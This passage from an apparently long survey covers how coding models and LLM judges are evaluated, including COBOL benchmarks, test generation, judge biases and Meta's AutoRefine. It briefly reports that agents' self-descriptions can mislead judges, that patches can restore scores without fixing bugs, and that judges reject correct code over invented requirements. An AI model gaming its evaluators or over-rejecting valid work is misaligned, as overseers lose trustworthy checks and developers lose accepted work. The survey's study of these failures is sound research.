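Studies of real projects have mixed results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% from the agent Devin and 11.5% from people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified fix within 30 days, and that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Unlike CodeThread, neither study separates code quality from task difficulty, because teams choose which tasks to give to agents.

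## COBOL: evaluation where tests and public code are scarce

Almost all the code in the benchmarks so far is public, and most of it is Python with good tests. Many old business systems are neither public nor well tested. The best-known examples are in COBOL, a business programming language more than sixty years old. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarizing COBOL programs, cites figures that COBOL systems process 80% of financial transactions and 95% of ATM transactions. It also cites a total of over 800 billion lines still in use, while *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites 220 billion, so these totals are rough guesses at best. Much of this is legacy code in the strict sense, meaning that other systems depend on it, its documentation is incomplete or misleading, and the people who wrote it are retiring.

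### Public and production COBOL

Banks, insurers and governments keep most of their COBOL confidential. According to *CoSTAR*, COBOL accounts for 0.0186% of programming-language tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Little COBOL is therefore available for training or testing models.

Public COBOL differs from the COBOL that companies run. *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher, 2026) describes public collections as a mixture of algorithm exercises and specialized scripts. These rarely use the file handling typical of business systems or copybooks, the shared data definitions that production programs include. The paper also measures 14 programs from a real payroll application. The median program had 4,660 lines and about 96 GOTO statements, which jump to another part of the program and make the code hard to follow. The largest had 28,387 lines and 1,678 GOTOs. By comparison,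 the public programs that Entin and colleagues used have a median of 32 lines.

Benchmarks like SWE-bench can't fill this gap, because outsiders can't get pull requests or tests from a bank's payment system. COBOL also has features that Python programmers rarely deal with. A COBOL program typically fixes the position and number of digits of every field in a record, and some versions of the language automatically give variables starting values. A high resolve rate on Python projects is little evidence that a model will preserve such details.

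### COBOL-Coder's pass rates

In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) further trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on COBOL. They collected 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub, but only 31,492 compiled, even after GPT-4o had up to three attempts to repair each faulty one. They added a much larger set of COBOL programs that GPT-4o had translated from Java.

They tested the result on three benchmarks:

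- COBOLEval has 146 problems adapted from HumanEval.
- COBOLCodeBench has 46 harder tasks, such as financial calculations and reports.
- COBOL-JavaTrans, which they built themselves, has 143 HumanEval problems with a solution in each language, for translation in both directions.

The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | COBOLEval | COBOLCodeBench | COBOL to Java | Java to COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
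| COBOL-Coder-14B | 49.3 | 4.4 | 83.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.4 | 0 | 85.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.8 | 0 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.1 | 2.2 | 89.5 | 3.9 |

The general models could read COBOL well enough to translate it but could hardly write it. Many of their programs didn't compile, and programs that compile can still be wrong. An earlier COBOL model, Mainframer 7B, produced programs that compiled for 69% of COBOLEval problems but passed the tests for only 6%. COBOL-Coder's score of 4.4% on the harder benchmark is two tasks out of 46.

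None of these tasks involves old code. Even the COBOL programs in COBOL-JavaTrans are new, because language models drafted them and people corrected them. The general models are also out of date. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026), three models from late 2025 translated programs into Python, and the translations matched about 96% to 97% of the expected outputs. The programs come from a public suite that thoroughly tests whether a compiler follows the 1985 COBOL standard, but the suite doesn't contain a company's undocumented business rules.

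### How experienced developers ranked the outputs

Dau and colleagues also asked three COBOL developers to rank the outputs of COBOL-Coder-14B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on ten tasks, without knowing which model wrote each output. The developers gave one overall ranking per task, based on correctness, readability and COBOL conventions.

| Kind of task | Order by pass@1 | Developers' rankings |
|---|---|---|
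| Writing COBOL | COBOL-Coder, GPT-4o, GPT-4 | COBOL-Coder first in 8 of 15, no preference in 3 |
| Java to COBOL | COBOL-Coder, GPT-4o, GPT-4 | COBOL-Coder first in 8 of 9 |
| COBOL to Java | GPT-4o, COBOL-Coder, GPT-4 | COBOL-Coder last in 5 of 6 |

The developers' rankings matched the test results on the best model for translating Java to COBOL, and more loosely for writing COBOL. For COBOL to Java, they preferred GPT-4 to COBOL-Coder in five of six rankings, although GPT-4 had a lower pass rate. They may have found GPT-4's Java more readable, but a single overall ranking can't confirm this. The comparison is also weak because it covers only two COBOL-to-Java tasks, and the developers ranked different programs from those in the benchmark.

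People can also misjudge code when they read it without running it. In an example from the survey, Dau and colleagues mark GPT-4's program as skipping the first record of a file because it reads a record before its loop starts. But the loop adds up that record's amounts before reading the next one, so the program doesn't skip the first record.

The developers said that before using such models at work, they would need checks for failed file operations, the ability to restart an interrupted job, and consistent use of the company's copybooks. Benchmarks made of small, separate programs hardly test for these.

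### Making clean programs worse on purpose

Espinasse and colleagues tried to create realistic programs that researchers could share. An agent running on GPT-5.4 writes a clean program from a specification for a bank, a payroll office or an insurer. Another agent then degrades it with patterns from real production code, such as GOTOs and unused variables. This agent stops after five rounds, or earlier if the program's size, complexity and other measures fall within ranges derived from the 14 payroll programs.

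The benchmark starts with a clean program and then degrades it, because an expert would struggle to check a messy program against its specification. Once an expert has checked the clean version, its outputs show what the degraded version should produce. The benchmark needs this check because grading a tool that extracts a program's business rules requires knowing what those rules are.

The degrading agent often changed what the program did. Only five of nine runs at the lowest level of complexity left the output files unchanged. The method compares the files only at the end, and the researchers think checking them after every round would work better.

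The programs were also not realistic enough. The agent made them larger by adding many near-copies of existing blocks. Two experts with decades of experience found the programs too clean for industrial COBOL. For example, they noted the lack of copybooks and saw that every IF block ended with an explicit END-IF, whereas old code more often ends them with a full stop, which is easy to misplace. Matching production code on a set of metrics was therefore not enough to make a program convincing.

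### Characterization tests

Characterization tests, which Feathers recommends, also compare outputs before and after a change. They record what old code does now, right or wrong. In the invoice example, a programmer would run an order of three items at $9.99, see $2.22 in tax and write a test that expects $2.22. The patch that "corrects" the rounding gives $2.25, so the test fails before any customer receives a wrong invoice. The test has to check the finished invoice, because the patch keeps the old routine for the monthly report, and a test that called this routine directly would still get $2.22 and pass.

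The test doesn't show whether $2.22 is the right amount. If the law requires the company to round once, the company has been charging too little tax, and a corrected program will fail the test until someone who knows the rule changes it. The test also can't be used to check new behaviour. The old routine has never applied a charity discount, so there is no recorded output to show whether the tax on three discounted items should be $2.01 or $2.02.

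### Generating the recordings automatically

Recording the behaviour of thousands of programs by hand would take a long time. Entin and colleagues automate it to check translations from COBOL to C:

1. GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler, converts the COBOL program into C.
2. A tool called KLEE analyses this C code by symbolic execution. It treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions that lead down each path through the program, and solves them to find an input for that path.
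3. A language model reads the COBOL and suggests further inputs, because some paths are too complicated for KLEE.
4. The original program runs on all these inputs, and its outputs become the expected results.
5. A language model repairs the translation when tests fail. Before the last attempt, the software shortens each failing input as far as it can while the failure persists, a technique called delta debugging.

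Suppose a program waives the delivery charge on orders above $50. KLEE would try to generate one order above $50 and one of $50 or less. But rounding down may not create a separate path, so tests could cover every path using only prices where rounding makes no difference.

The researchers tested the method on 319 short programs with four older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and scored each translation on a separate set of 500 altered inputs per program. The models' first translations gave the right output for 29% to 39% of inputs on average, and SEDCoT raised this to between 58% and 72%. Repairs based only on KLEE's inputs reached 59% to 66%, compared with 49% to 55% for those based only on the language models' inputs. Both sets of inputs ran a similar share of the code, so line coverage was a poor predictor of which tests would help.

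No translation passed all 500 tests for its program. This overstates the problem, since many of the inputs contain shuffled text or unprintable characters that ordinary users would never type, and the expected result is whatever the old program happened to do with them. Someone who knows the system would have to judge whether a difference on such an input matters, based on the data the system receives.

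GnuCOBOL scores perfectly on these tests because the expected results come from running GnuCOBOL itself. But it turned one small program into 283 lines of C and two supporting files, where a person needed about 20 lines. When twelve computer science students rated the readability of translations of ten programs, GnuCOBOL's code averaged 1.34 out of 5, compared with 3.78 to 4.05 for the models' translations and 4.35 for human-written C programs. Choosing a translation by tests alone would therefore favour the version that programmers would find hardest to maintain.

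*IRONPROOF* (2026) uses a solver instead of tests to check whether a COBOL program and its Python translation are equivalent. In principle, this could reveal a rounding difference that the chosen test inputs miss. But its parser recognizes only ten types of COBOL construct, and a proof of equivalence doesn't show whether the COBOL program's behaviour was right either.

### Mutation scores and test maintenance

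Programmers have to update tests when the code changes for good reasons. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write missing tests, repair broken ones and update outdated ones in 1,539 scenarios from Python, Java and Go projects. To create the updating tasks, the researchers paired the current code with an older version of its test file.

They judged the tests partly by mutation score, which measures how well tests detect mistakes. Software makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 14 of 20 copies, the score is 70%. One copy of the invoice routine might round each invoice line up instead of down. Tests with $100 prices would still pass, but the test that expects $2.22 would get $2.25 and fail. Both kinds of test run the line of code that does the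 rounding, so line coverage can't distinguish them.

GPT-5 did best of the six models, with a pass rate of 42.4% after up to three attempts. It raised the mutation score by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but most of that came from Go, which gained 28.1 points, compared with 1.9 in Java and 0.5 in Python. Updating old tests was harder for the models than writing new ones or repairing broken ones.

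All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The tasks are also easier to work with than most legacy code, since Bruches and colleagues kept only projects that build automatically and have tests covering at least 40% of the relevant code. Mutation scores, like characterization tests, are based on the assumption that the current program is correct, so a test that exposes a real bug fails on the unaltered program and counts against the model that wrote it.

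### Judges without reference answers

Few people can provide the trusted labels needed to calibrate an LLM judge for COBOL. Dau and colleagues had to recruit their three developers from their own network.

The available evidence suggests that LLM judges of COBOL code need careful checking. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four judges from IBM's production systems on 100 COBOL programs with planted errors. The judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors. They often failed to notice missing code, such as a check that a file operation had worked. With hints from a rule-based program, the best judge found 74%. The true detection rates may be lower, because the researchers estimated the total number of errors by combining what the judge and the rule-based program had found, which leaves out errors that both missed.

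*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) reports that LLM judges often lack adequate knowledge of the IBM middleware that COBOL programs run on, such as CICS, which handles transactions.

LLM judges' readability ratings can also differ from people's. On the ten programs in Entin and colleagues' study, a Grok model gave the human-written code 3.40 out of 5 and each of the four models' translations at least 4.00, while the students rated the human-written code highest.

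Companies want plain-English summaries of COBOL code before they rewrite it, but usually have no correct summaries to compare with. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models summarize the same code and a judge check whether the summaries agree. The researchers also measure how uncertain a model was about its wording and whether the summary leaves out important code.

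They acknowledge that this method can't detect errors shared by all the models and the judge. For example, every model might say that the invoice routine adds 7.5% sales tax but omit the rounding. Their agreement would then make an incomplete summary look reliable.

Experts with more than 15 years of experience still had to write reference summaries to validate the method, for a public demonstration application from Amazon. They accepted 16 of the 17 summaries that the method rated highly and none of the three it rated lowest. With only 17 cases, the true acceptance rate for highly rated summaries could plausibly be as low as about 70%. The paper describes a sample of 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30. The experiment also used summaries from a single model, so it didn't test the proposed check for agreement between models.

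### What Google counted as success

A company that migrates its own code can also measure how much work a model saves. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects in C++ and Java. In one, Google's advertising business was running out of 32-bit IDs and had to switch to 64-bit ones across a codebase of more than 500 million lines.

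Google counted a migration as a success if AI saved at least half the time for the whole job, including finding the code to change, reviewing the changes and releasing them. Nikolov and colleagues preferred this measure to the share of AI-written code that engineers committed, because even an imperfect draft can show an engineer where changes are needed. Engineers estimated that the switch to 64-bit numbers took about 50% less time than a similar manual migration. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that three developers completed 39 such migrations in twelve months, with a model generating 74% of the 595 code changes. The developers estimated the time saved themselves, and the study had no control group.

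Google used existing tests but also had the model add numbers above ten billion to them, because tests with small numbers, which fit into 32 bits, might pass even if the migration had failed. Engineers then reviewed the changes and usually had to undo some of them, and Google released the new code gradually.

Few organizations with old COBOL have test suites, code search tools and reviewers comparable to Google's. Even at Google, review was the bottleneck when a model updated 5,359 old test files, although about 87% of the generated code was committed unchanged. A bank with a handful of COBOL experts would probably reach that limit sooner. Measuring the time saved during a migration also leaves out later maintenance costs, and Nikolov and colleagues write that any long-term effect on code quality "remains to be seen".

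## TRACE: how LLM judges and developers differ over code

Even at Google, human review limited how fast a model could update old tests. An LLM judge could take over some of that work if its verdicts matched those of developers. TRACE, a method from March 2026, compares the two. The best judges tested predicted developers' choices only slightly better than chance.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

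Besides the task and the code, a judge's prompt can include a reference answer, a list of criteria or steps to follow, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The judge either scores one answer, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or chooses the better of two. Some developers run the judge several times and take the average or the majority verdict.

In one example, the task is to swap two numbers, and the answer is the single line `a^=b^=a^=b`. The judge gives this 5 out of 5 for functionality but 3 for readability, since few programmers would understand the trick at a glance. A unit test would only check that the numbers were swapped.

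Judges can also assess whether a patch changes more than it should or ignores a project's conventions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge alongside unit tests. In each of three trials, the judge grades a patch's clarity, design and fit with the repository from 0 (a defect that should block the merge) to 2 (clearly good). The patch passes if its median total is at least 3 and no quality gets a 0 more than once. In the invoice example, the copied routine might get 2 for clarity, 1 for fit and 0 for design because it duplicates code. That total of 3 is high enough, but the patch fails if design gets a 0 in two of the three trials. Lu and colleagues drop a task if the developers' original patch fails the same check.

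A judge also doesn't need to run the code, which helps with old systems that are hard to set up. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning programs with planted bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a patch's changes and stored records about the bugs. It can fail a patch that restores the program's score without addressing the real bug.

To see how well judges' scores match people's, Wang and colleagues graded 450 model answers by hand. The best judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translating code and 0.69 for writing it. A simple measure of text overlap with a reference answer reached 0.34 and 0.65, so the judges were hardly better than this measure at scoring answers to code-writing tasks. When the judges compared two answers, they often changed their choice after the researchers swapped the order.

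### Predicting developers' choices

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, introduced TRACE and applied it to 500 real choices in each of three settings:

- **Completion**: an extension for the code editor VS Code showed a developer two ways to continue the code, and the developer inserted one.
- **Editing**: a developer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edits.
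- **Chat**: a user of the website Chatbot Arena asked for code and picked the better of two replies.

TRACE tested 13 judges: seven general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four models trained specifically as judges, and two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like an answer. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A judge with position bias, such as one that always picks the answer shown first, contradicts itself when the order changes. The researchers report one accuracy that leaves out contradictory verdicts and another that, going by the arithmetic, counts them as wrong. For completions, the published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 408 of the 500 pairs, and that 278 of those verdicts matched the developer's choice. Its accuracy is therefore 68.1% when contradictory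 verdicts are left out and 55.6% when they count as wrong.

Leaving out contradictory verdicts overstates the accuracy of a judge that rarely gives stable ones. With those verdicts excluded, Atla Selene 1, a model trained as a judge, has the highest accuracy for chat, 67.4%, but it was stable on only 181 of the 500 pairs. GPT-5 mini scored 65.6% on 439 pairs and would be far more useful. Counting contradictory verdicts as wrong is too harsh, since a user could toss a coin for those pairs and be right half the time. The table therefore adds the accuracy expected from a coin toss on those pairs.

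| Setting | Best on stable verdicts only | Best with unstable verdicts counted as wrong | Best with a coin toss for unstable verdicts | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3% |
| Editing | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 47.0% (PairRM) | 53.5% (Skywork Critic) | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 57.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 63.7% (GPT-5 mini) | 70.0% |

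The two reward models, GRM-Gemma-2B and PairRM, lead when unstable verdicts count as wrong because the order of the answers doesn't affect them.

The last column shows how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user. These figures are a better target for a judge than 100%, because people themselves disagree on some choices. But they come from only 30 examples per setting. The true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 81% for editing and from 52% to 83% for chat, so the data don't show that people predict these choices better than the best judges do. For completion the range is 66% to 93%, so people probably do better there.

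Mittal and colleagues included only completions in which the developer took the second suggestion, because people sometimes accept the first without reading the other. This filter removes careless choices but makes the sample less typical. In all three settings, people may have chosen code that later turned out to be wrong, so a judge whose choice differs from the developer's isn't necessarily mistaken.

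### Function and clarity

TRACE also estimates which qualities influence judges and developers:

1. GPT-4o lists differences between the paired answers in a sample, and three engineers explain their own choices. A language model merges the results into ten criteria for each setting.
2. For every pair and criterion, GPT-5.1 records which answer does better: −1 for one answer, 1 for the other and 0 for a tie.
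3. A logistic regression estimates how much weight each criterion has in the developers' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge.

In outline, the regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Here p is the chance of choosing a given answer, each s is the mark for one criterion and each β is that criterion's weight. For completions, GPT-5's weight for explicitness and clarity was 0.50 lower than the developers', and its weight for functional and logical alignment was 0.57 higher. A gain in clarity that doubled the developers' odds of choosing a completion would multiply GPT-5's odds by about 1.2 (2 × e^−0.50). A gain in logic that doubled the developers' odds would multiply GPT-5's by about 3.5 (2 × e^0.57).

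Several other judges differed from developers in the same way. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a judge can check the logic in the code it receives, while clarity depends partly on a team's conventions. In chat, judges gave more weight than people did to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. Results varied more for editing, where DeepSeek-R1 gave clarity less weight than developers did but Skywork Critic gave it more.

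One completion task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than that day's price. One suggestion set the first day's result explicitly and started its loop on the second day. The other was shorter and handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the shorter one.

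These differences in priorities are less certain than the accuracy figures. Mittal and colleagues report 35 significant gaps between a judge and the developers, but they made 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria), and about 20 of those would appear significant at the 95% level by chance. The study also compares every judge with the same estimate of developers' priorities, so an error in that estimate would make many judges look wrong in the same direction. GPT-5.1 decided which answers were clearer, and although its scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the scoring, people might have scored the answers differently.

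If judges put function ahead of clarity, that bias matters more for legacy code than for a quick script. The next developer has to understand the code, and other systems may depend on what looks like a flaw in its logic.

### Notes that change the verdict on the same code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested whether irrelevant information changes a judge's verdict. They used 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They swapped the order of the answers and also attached one of eleven notes to the answer shown first, without changing any code. A note might describe the answer as a refined revision or as the work of a well-known model.

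The table shows how often each judge chose the first answer on code-writing tasks. A good judge would choose it often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong, regardless of the note. The researchers tested the GPT model only with the right answer first.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: right / wrong | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong | GPT: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 56% | 68% / 25% | 80% |
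| Follows an expert handbook | 78% / 76% | 72% / 28% | 84% |
| Has a confident tone | 93% / 92% | 76% / 33% | 89% |
| Is a refined revision | 87% / 83% | 77% / 35% | 89% |
| Is long and detailed | 30% / 28% | 58% / 20% | 70% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 64% / 54% | 67% / 26% | 80% |

Even without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. With the note about a confident tone, it chose the first answer more than 90% of the time, regardless of the code. Qwen3-4B was much better at telling the answers apart, but the same note raised its rate of choosing the first answer by about nine percentage points, whether that answer was right or wrong. The GPT model's rise from 80% to 89% therefore doesn't show better judgement. It would probably have accepted more wrong answers too if they had come first with the same note.

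The two Qwen models also had opposite position biases. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer in 58% of cases overall and Qwen3-4B in 46%. Developers therefore can't correct for position with one fixed adjustment and have to run each comparison in both orders.

Verbosity bias usually means that a judge favours longer answers. Here, all three judges were less likely to choose the first answer when a note described it as long and detailed. The answer itself was no longer than before, so the experiment measures how judges react to a description of length. The self-preference test also relied on a note. Telling a judge that an answer came from its own model family had little effect, but a model may still favour its own style without a label, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

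Notes affected the GPT model more when it had to choose the correct unit test. It chose correctly 77% of the time without a note, 69% with the note about an expert handbook, 63% with one naming a famous model and 61% with one about rich formatting and trivia.

A human reviewer might also trust code more after reading that someone had revised it. But a coding agent can describe its own patch, so a judge that believes such descriptions is easy to mislead. One precaution is to give the judge only the task and the code.

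Running a judge twice is a poor check for these biases. With identical prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on 59% of the code-writing pairs. The note about a confident tone raised this to 86%, because the judge nearly always chose the first answer. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and they left the rest out of their accuracy figures.

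### Judges that reject correct code

An LLM judge can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to decide from the task description and the code alone whether a solution met the requirements. Under one prompt they answered only yes or no, under another they also had to explain their answer, and under the longest they had to provide both an explanation and a corrected program.

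On MBPP, a set of short beginner Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct solutions with the shortest prompt, 74.1% when it had to explain and 87.9% when it also had to supply a fix. Its acceptance of faulty solutions fell from 3.7% to almost nothing. The prompts mattered much less for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions with the shortest prompt and 62.3% with the longest.

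Suppose a team submits 100 patches, 80 of them correct. At its MBPP rates, GPT-4o would reject about 48 patches with the shortest prompt, 19 of them bad. With the longest prompt, it would reject about 90, 20 of them bad. A developer would then have to check about 40 more false alarms to find one more bad patch.

Nearly half of the false rejections with an explanation were based on a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input that would trigger it. Another 14% were based on an invented requirement. Some rejections may be reasonable, since a short description can allow several interpretations and the official solution follows only one. Even so, a judge with these error rates would create a lot of work.

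Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the judge's proposed fix. Their software tests both the original program and the fix, using the benchmark's tests and extra ones that GPT-4o writes. If the original passes and the fix either behaves identically or breaks something, the software overrules the rejection. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, and it accepted only 0.4% of faulty programs.

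This method requires running the code, so it loses one of a judge's main advantages. It also depends on good tests, which legacy code often lacks. Suppose a judge correctly rejects the copied invoice routine because it changes the rounding, and proposes a fix that restores the old rule. If all the tests use round prices, the faulty patch and the fixed version both pass with identical results. The software would then treat the fix as unnecessary and accept the faulty patch.

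### Human disagreement and shared rubrics

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied how much people at Google agree on whether a patch is valid. Three of the researchers assessed 52 test-passing patches for five bugs. Each rater first wrote a rubric listing what a valid fix had to do, then marked every patch as valid or invalid.

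They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.31. The raters disagreed, for example, about the cause of a bug or whether to accept unnecessary changes. When the same person assessed the patches again with a colleague's rubric, many verdicts changed.

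The three raters then discussed their differences and wrote a shared rubric for each bug. Three new raters rated the same patches with these rubrics and reached a kappa of 0.66. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what counts as a valid fix, which a team can settle in advance.

Shi and colleagues next gave rubrics to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug report and the human fix, and two developers checked every draft. They changed 44 of the 50, most often to remove unnecessary requirements. Ten drafts followed the human fix so closely that they would have excluded other good solutions. OpenAI's audits found the same fault in strict tests.

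The judge then assessed 115 patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the consensus of three human raters. The two agreed on 90 patches, or 78%. Chance alone would give about 49% agreement, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57. On the 81 patches where the human raters had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75.

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 unanimous patches | Share of valid patches it accepted, all 115 |
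|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric revised by developers | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Unrevised draft rubric | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66% |
| Draft rubric without the standard template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Human fix instead of a rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84% |

Giving the judge the human fix is a common setup, but it worked much less well than a revised rubric. A fix shows one correct solution but not which parts of it are essential.

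With the revised rubrics, the judge accepted 63 patches, of which 22 were invalid, and rejected 52, of which only 3 were valid. Its rejections were therefore reliable, but its approvals were not. Human raters had initially disagreed on 14 of the 22 wrongly accepted patches. In Jin and Chen's experiments, most models were instead too strict, so a team can't know which way its own judge errs without checking.

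The raters in this study were among the paper's authors. The bugs came from automatic tools that detect problems such as memory errors, and these tools' reports are unusually precise. A rubric would be harder to write for a vague request to change an old system. It would cover the invoice rounding only if someone who knew about the monthly report helped write it. A company without such experts might instead calibrate a judge on past outcomes, as Meta did with AutoRefine.

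### Results with newer judges

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three sets of human ratings, which cover code summaries, commit messages (developers' descriptions of their changes) and the readability of short Java methods. The new models did not consistently agree with the human ratings better than the judges from the original studies, such as GPT-4.

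People disagreed widely on some of these tasks. For readability, agreement among nine computer science students was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For nearly half of the commit messages, the highest and lowest of six ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

Researchers usually compare a judge with the median of all the human ratings. He et al. added a fairer human baseline by comparing each rater with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies scored below this baseline overall.

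Some LLM judges seemed to do better than people on the most disputed items, though much of this came from how researchers select those items. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagree, so those raters necessarily look inconsistent on it, and anyone whose rating wasn't used to select the item has an advantage. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that person also appeared to beat the others on disputed code summaries.

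These tasks measure opinions about text and readability, so newer judges may still have become better at finding faults in patches. They also seem to have an easier time with narrow factual questions, such as the error-handling questions that DeepSeek-V4 Pro answered in the CodeThread study.

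## Meta's AutoRefine: calibrating an LLM judge on merged and abandoned changes

For the Google judge, developers had to check a rubric for every bug. In *AutoRefine* (2026), Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta use labels that take less work to collect, such as whether a change passed its tests or whether developers merged or abandoned it. Their method rewrites a judge's prompt until its verdicts match these outcomes. The calibrated judge did fairly well when it could compare a patch with a known good one. The evidence that merge decisions can be used to calibrate a judge is much weaker.

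### Why outcomes are attractive as labels

Meta's coding agents restructure code, speed it up and clean it up, and for much of this work no test can settle whether the result is good. Tests can show that a refactoring broke something, but according to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), an unchanged program also preserves its behaviour. If a company asked an agent to combine the copied invoice routine with the original, a patch that did nothing would pass every test.

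Companies therefore use LLM judges to help decide which of these changes reach a human reviewer. Calibrating a judge by hand takes a lot of work, and the labels go out of date whenever the agent, its model or the code changes. As a result, many teams never validate their judge's prompt.

Outcomes take no extra work to collect, but they can be noisy labels for a judge to learn from, for two reasons. A change may fail because of something the judge isn't shown, such as a hidden test. Developers may also abandon a change for a reason unrelated to the code, such as a colleague having already done the work.

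### The loop and the teacher

AutoRefine tries to remove this noise with a second model, the teacher. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The teacher reads everything that the judge will read, plus the outcome. If it can explain the outcome from that material, it keeps the label and writes a justification. Otherwise it drops the example. It can also correct a label, but did so for only 2 of 512 merged or abandoned changes.
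2. The judge grades the remaining examples without seeing the outcomes, and software compares its verdicts with the labels.
3. For each disagreement, another model reads the judge's reasoning next to the label and the teacher's justification, and suggests edits to the judge's prompt. Every new reason to reject a change has to come with a new reason to accept one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.
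4. A model applies the edits within a length limit, and the process returns to step 2, for at most five rounds.
5. The prompt that does best on a separate validation set wins. The teacher removes nothing from this set.

Suppose an agent "corrects" the rounding in the invoice routine and a hidden test of the monthly report fails. The patch looks sensible and doesn't include the report's code, so the teacher would probably drop the example. Dropping it stops the judge from learning to reject code that looks sensible for no visible reason. But the judge also learns nothing from the kind of failure that matters most in legacy code.

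The justifications in step 1 seem useful, although the best evidence for them comes from outside programming. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning judges at Netflix that check short texts about why a viewer might like a title. On one of three criteria, tuning on human raters' verdicts alone brought almost no improvement, but adding the raters' reasons did improve the results. On another, adding the reasons made no difference. However, Netflix's reasons came from people, whereas AutoRefine's teacher writes its justifications after seeing the outcome, so they may be plausible without giving the real cause.

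### Scott's π

Shahidi and colleagues measure how well a judge agrees with the labels using Scott's π. The formula is the same as for kappa, except for the estimate of chance agreement. For π, one puts the judge's verdicts and the labels into a single pool and calculates the share of passes, P, and the share of failures, F. Then

chance agreement = P² + F²

Take a judge that passes everything, and give it the 85 patches in Meta's test set, of which 72 passed the tests and 13 failed. It agrees with the tests on 72 of 85 patches, or 84.7%, which sounds respectable. The pool contains 170 entries, 157 passes and 13 failures, so P is 0.9235 and F is 0.0765. Chance agreement is 0.8588, and

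π = (0.8471 − 0.8588) / (1 − 0.8588) = −0.08

Kappa would be exactly 0. The value of π is slightly lower because it also includes a penalty for the judge passing a larger share of patches than the tests did.

Raw agreement often makes real judges look better than they are, too. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), an early study that used π for this purpose, a Llama-3 8B judge agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a π of only 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a chat benchmark and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every one.

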